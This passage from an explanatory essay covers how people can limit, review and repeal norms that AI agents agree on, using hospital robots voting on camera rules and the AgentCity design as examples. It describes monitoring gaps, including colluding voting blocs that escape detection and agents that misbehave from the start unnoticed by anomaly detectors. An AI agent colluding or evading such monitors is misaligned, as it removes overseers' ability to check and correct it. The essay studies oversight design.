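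This reply is persuasive for many norms, but it requires a statistical match with the opinions of the people the norm will govern. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students came from Poland, Canada and the United States, so their choices give no authority to a rule about patients elsewhere. A majority may also lack the authority to make some decisions, such as whether to film a particular patient in bed.

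Predicting that someone would agree is also different from getting their agreement. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would accept an operation still has to ask. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, uses the term "legitimacy gap" for the general problem that representatives make decisions in place of the people they represent. Elected politicians create this gap as well, but voters chose them and can remove them. A more accurate delegate would make fewer mistakes about its principal's wishes, but it would still need the principal to authorize it to act on them.

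Deck and colleagues argue that a mismatch between agents and people can still be useful. If the robots vote for corridor cameras and the patients oppose them, the robots may have data on falls that the patients have never heard of, or their models may give less weight to privacy. In the first case, the hospital can tell the patients about the falls and ask them again. In the second, the legitimacy argument does not justify letting the robots outvote the patients.

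## How can people limit and review what agents agree on?

Even if robots may not outvote patients, the hospital can let them work out the camera rule under supervision. People can limit what the robots may propose, test or approve the norm they agree on before it takes effect, and monitor its effects afterwards. Limits set in advance take the least attention per norm, but they depend on people foreseeing problems. Reviewing a norm after it takes effect lets people use evidence of how it works, though the robots may already have filmed someone by then.

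### Before the vote

The hospital could entrench a rule, so that no vote by the robots can change it. If it entrenches a ban on recording in patients' rooms, option A (record everywhere) is not on the ballot, and the nine robots choose corridor cameras over no cameras by six votes to three. It could entrench the voting procedure too, so that a majority can't abolish the complaints process or give itself extra votes.

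Once people have written the ban, a program can reject a forbidden proposal immediately. If the ban leaves only two options, the ballot also can't produce a cycle or reward a false vote. But whoever removes an option may be choosing the winner. When the original three robots' preferences formed a cycle, removing A would have made B win, removing B would have made C win, and removing C would have made A win. The hospital therefore needs a reason for the ban that it would still give if a different option benefited.

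An entrenched rule doesn't protect against problems its drafters didn't foresee. For example, in the new wing where beds stand in the corridor, robots could film patients in bed without entering a room. A mistake in an entrenched rule is also hard to fix, because the robots can't remove it even by unanimous vote.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes fixing values as well as rules. The design adapts the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs to survive, and specifies sixteen institutions for agents that meet on the open internet. The top institution keeps a set of commitments to human values, which determine what rules the constitution below it may contain. The constitution defines what agents may do, gives people rights to information, redress and override, and includes a procedure for amendments. Ruan compares this arrangement to a thermostat, which uses little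 energy but controls the furnace.

In the hospital, the commitment might be that robots don't film patients receiving care, and the constitution might ban recording in patients' rooms. When beds appear in the corridor, the commitment gives people a reason to block recording there, although the constitution doesn't mention corridors. Somebody still has to decide what counts as receiving care. Ruan also includes a process for revising the commitments with human input.

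Ruan looked for 64 governance functions in OpenClaw, a large ecosystem of independently run agents, and found 12. Ruan saw no sign of a constitution, an appeals body or an institution to preserve values. This doesn't show that adding them would work. Ruan presents the architecture as a design specification and warns that building only part of it could do harm. For example, if there are rules for excluding agents but no appeals process, excluded agents could have no way to contest the decision.

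### At the vote

A sandbox can test a norm before it takes effect. In Rehm's fishing game, the sandbox rejected any law that created or destroyed resources, put the treasury into debt or left no members. It also rejected catch limits that would starve an agent even after it had used its savings. These checks enforced the game's arithmetic but didn't protect individual members, so a law that expelled four of the five could still pass the sandbox.

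The same checks ran every round after a law took effect. If the law broke a limit, the system corrected or cancelled the change and notified all the agents, but the law stayed in force. A hospital should also send these notices to a person, since the norm in operation may no longer be the one people approved.

The hospital could replay last month's deliveries under option B and count missed rounds, flat batteries and patients caught on camera. This replay would have caught the three norms that together drained a robot's battery. It would miss a clause that applies only during a fire alarm if there was no alarm last month. Rehm points out that people can run a coded law on hypothetical situations, so the hospital could add invented days with alarms, crowded corridors and beds in unusual places. For a norm written in ordinary language, somebody would first have to mark the corridors on the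 robots' map. The hospital could also require a minimum alignment score for privacy, though the score would have the same weaknesses as the formula used to calculate it.

People who approve agents' agreements can catch problems that nobody thought to program the agents to check for. A nurse might notice that a camera in the corridor outside an HIV clinic reveals who attends the clinic, even if the camera never films a consultation.

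Rehm's games give a rough idea of how long human review could take. In the 120 games with ordinary self-rule, agents made about 18 valid proposals per game and passed between four and five. At ten minutes per proposal, a person would need about three hours per game to review them all, or about 44 minutes to review only those that passed. Extended reasoning could add to the work. In the fatal setting, groups passed 3.7 laws per game without it and 10.6 with it, so reviewing the passed laws would take 106 minutes instead of 37.

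A hurried reviewer may start approving everything, and may also see only the kind of preview that swayed the agents' votes. Approval also causes delays. If a burst pipe closes a corridor at two in the morning, the robots can't wait for a committee. The hospital could let them adopt a new route at once, which would expire the next day unless somebody approved it. A norm that permits more recording should wait for approval, because nobody can undo the filming.

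### After the norm takes effect

A norm that suited people at first may stop suiting them. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a group as in equilibrium when its norms match its members' values. It treats an agent and its principal as one member, and the principal is accountable for that member's actions. The match can break down when people with different values join, when people discover what they value only once they have to act on it, or when technology or regulations change. For example, a software update that adds face recognition could turn corridor footage into a list of visitors.

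Compliance is a poor measure of how well norms match human values, because members may obey a norm either because they support it or because they fear sanctions. Ajmeri and colleagues would also track protests, loss of trust and emotional reactions. They suggest letting members deliberately break a norm in low-risk cases and explain why, which would provide useful feedback. They would use all these signs to build indices of misalignment for individuals, for groups and over time.

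The paper gives no formulas for the indices, but an invented example shows why a single average isn't enough. In a survey of 200 hospital patients, 30 (15%) object to corridor cameras. Twelve of the objectors are among the 20 maternity patients surveyed, so 60% of maternity patients object, compared with 10% of the others. The hospital might remove the cameras from the corridor outside maternity and keep them elsewhere.

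Ajmeri and colleagues expect revision to depend on how large the misalignment is and how long it lasts. They propose a tipping point at which changed values lead to changed norms, for instance when members lose confidence that the organisation can protect something they care about. The hospital might review the camera rule whenever more than 30% of a ward's patients object for three weeks in a row. The threshold matters because people stop trusting norms that change too slowly, and members can't coordinate if norms change too quickly. Nobody has established where such thresholds should lie, and the paper, which is a research agenda, calls for models and simulations to estimate them.

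A norm may also reach a tipping point at which it changes people's values. Patients might get used to the cameras, and the index would then improve even though the robots film as much as before. *Full-Stack Alignment* distinguishes values that people revise after reflection from values that drift under outside pressure or manipulation. The hospital couldn't tell the two apart by counting objections, so it would have to ask patients why they had stopped objecting.

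Being able to complain matters especially to patients because no robot votes on their behalf. Ruan compares enforcement without appeals to a city with police but no courts. But patients who don't know that a robot filmed them won't complain, so the hospital would also have to inspect samples of footage. That would further reduce patients' privacy, because the inspectors would see them too. Ruan suggests having software flag unusual changes in agents' behaviour for people to review. This would leave people with less to review, but the software could miss robots that had behaved badly from the start, since their behaviour wouldn't change.

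Repeal has to be quick to be useful. *Full-Stack Alignment* observes that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. A hospital could let one staff member suspend a norm immediately, and make every norm expire unless someone renews it. It would also need a rule for deleting old footage, because repealing a recording norm stops only new recording.

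### AgentCity

AgentCity, a design from April 2026, combines limits before the vote with human review afterwards. Ruan is also its lead designer, so its similarities to *Governance by Design* don't independently support either. AgentCity responds to the worry that agents with different owners could plan work, carry it out and judge the results without any outsider being able to check. It divides these powers. Agents write the working rules, software enforces them, and people settle disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave.

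The rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run as written on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. People write the contracts that define the members, their purpose and the procedures, and agents can't change these. The agents write only operational contracts, which mostly divide a project into tasks with budgets, deadlines and quality standards. A proposal becomes a contract in six steps:

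1. An agent proposes a plan, normally with at least five sponsors.
2. A "regulator" agent publishes performance data. The agents then take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds, in random speaking order.
3. The agents rank all the options, and at least 60% must take part. The Copeland rule picks the winner, with Minimax to break ties.
4. Software checks the winner's budget, the abilities it requires, its respect for the division of powers, and whether its tasks fit together.
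5. Another agent enters the approved terms into a contract template.
6. Software compares the contract with the proposal and rejects any mismatch.

The last step would help ensure that the norm in force is the one the agents approved. AgentCity claims that the fourth step makes unconstitutional rules impossible, but a plan to film patients could pass all four checks if it stayed within budget.

Contracts can take effect without human approval. Afterwards, software freezes agents that behave abnormally and refers them to a panel of at least five people. The panel can keep an agent frozen, amend the constitution or take money from the owner's deposit. Under the default settings, the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would also have to adjust its finances.

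AgentCity looks for voting blocs by flagging agents with very similar rankings. This would work badly for the camera rule, because two robots that ranked its three options at random would match one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five options. The pharmacy's four robots would also appear to be colluding, although they rank the options identically because they represent the same department. The designers acknowledge that small coalitions, or ones that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection.

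*Full-Stack Alignment* gives a reason to doubt the central claim that a whole group of agents will serve people if each agent answers to its owner. A system that does exactly what its organisation wants can still harm people whose interests conflict with the organisation's goals. For example, a pharmacy robot that records as much as possible may be doing exactly what the pharmacy wants, but the patients it films don't own a robot that could represent their interests.

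AgentCity's planned tests would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four forms of governance, and then try groups of 50 to 1,000. So far, its designers have described only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, and Rehm noted in September 2026 that AgentCity had reported no completed evaluation. Even the full experiment would replace the human panel with fixed decision rules, so it couldn't measure how quickly or consistently people would judge real cases.

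### Does a human veto make the vote pointless?

A strong veto may seem to leave the robots nothing to decide. If people approve only the norms they would have chosen anyway, they could save time by writing the norms themselves.

But people can often recognise a good norm more easily than they can find one. If the hospital settles three of ten optional norms itself, the number of possible sets falls from 1,024 to 128. The robots can test all 128 on last month's deliveries and vote on the ones that work, so a person only has to judge the winner. The robots can also settle matters that staff have no view on, such as which robot waits at a narrow door.

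A veto also leaves the robots more influence than the objection suggests. Suppose the robots currently record everywhere, and a patients' representative with a veto would prefer no cameras, with corridor cameras as her second choice. If the robots propose corridor cameras, she should approve, because a veto would leave the current norm in place. If a veto instead stopped all recording until a new norm passed, she could reject the proposal and get her first choice. The hospital therefore has to choose what happens after a veto as carefully as it chooses who holds the veto.

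Leaving the details to the robots is harder to defend when a detail raises the same moral question as the norm. Keeping footage for thirty days instead of one, for example, could let a manager trace a colleague's visits to the HIV clinic, so people should set that limit themselves even though it looks like a technical setting. If reviewers keep rejecting the robots' proposals on one subject, the hospital should probably stop letting the robots vote on it.
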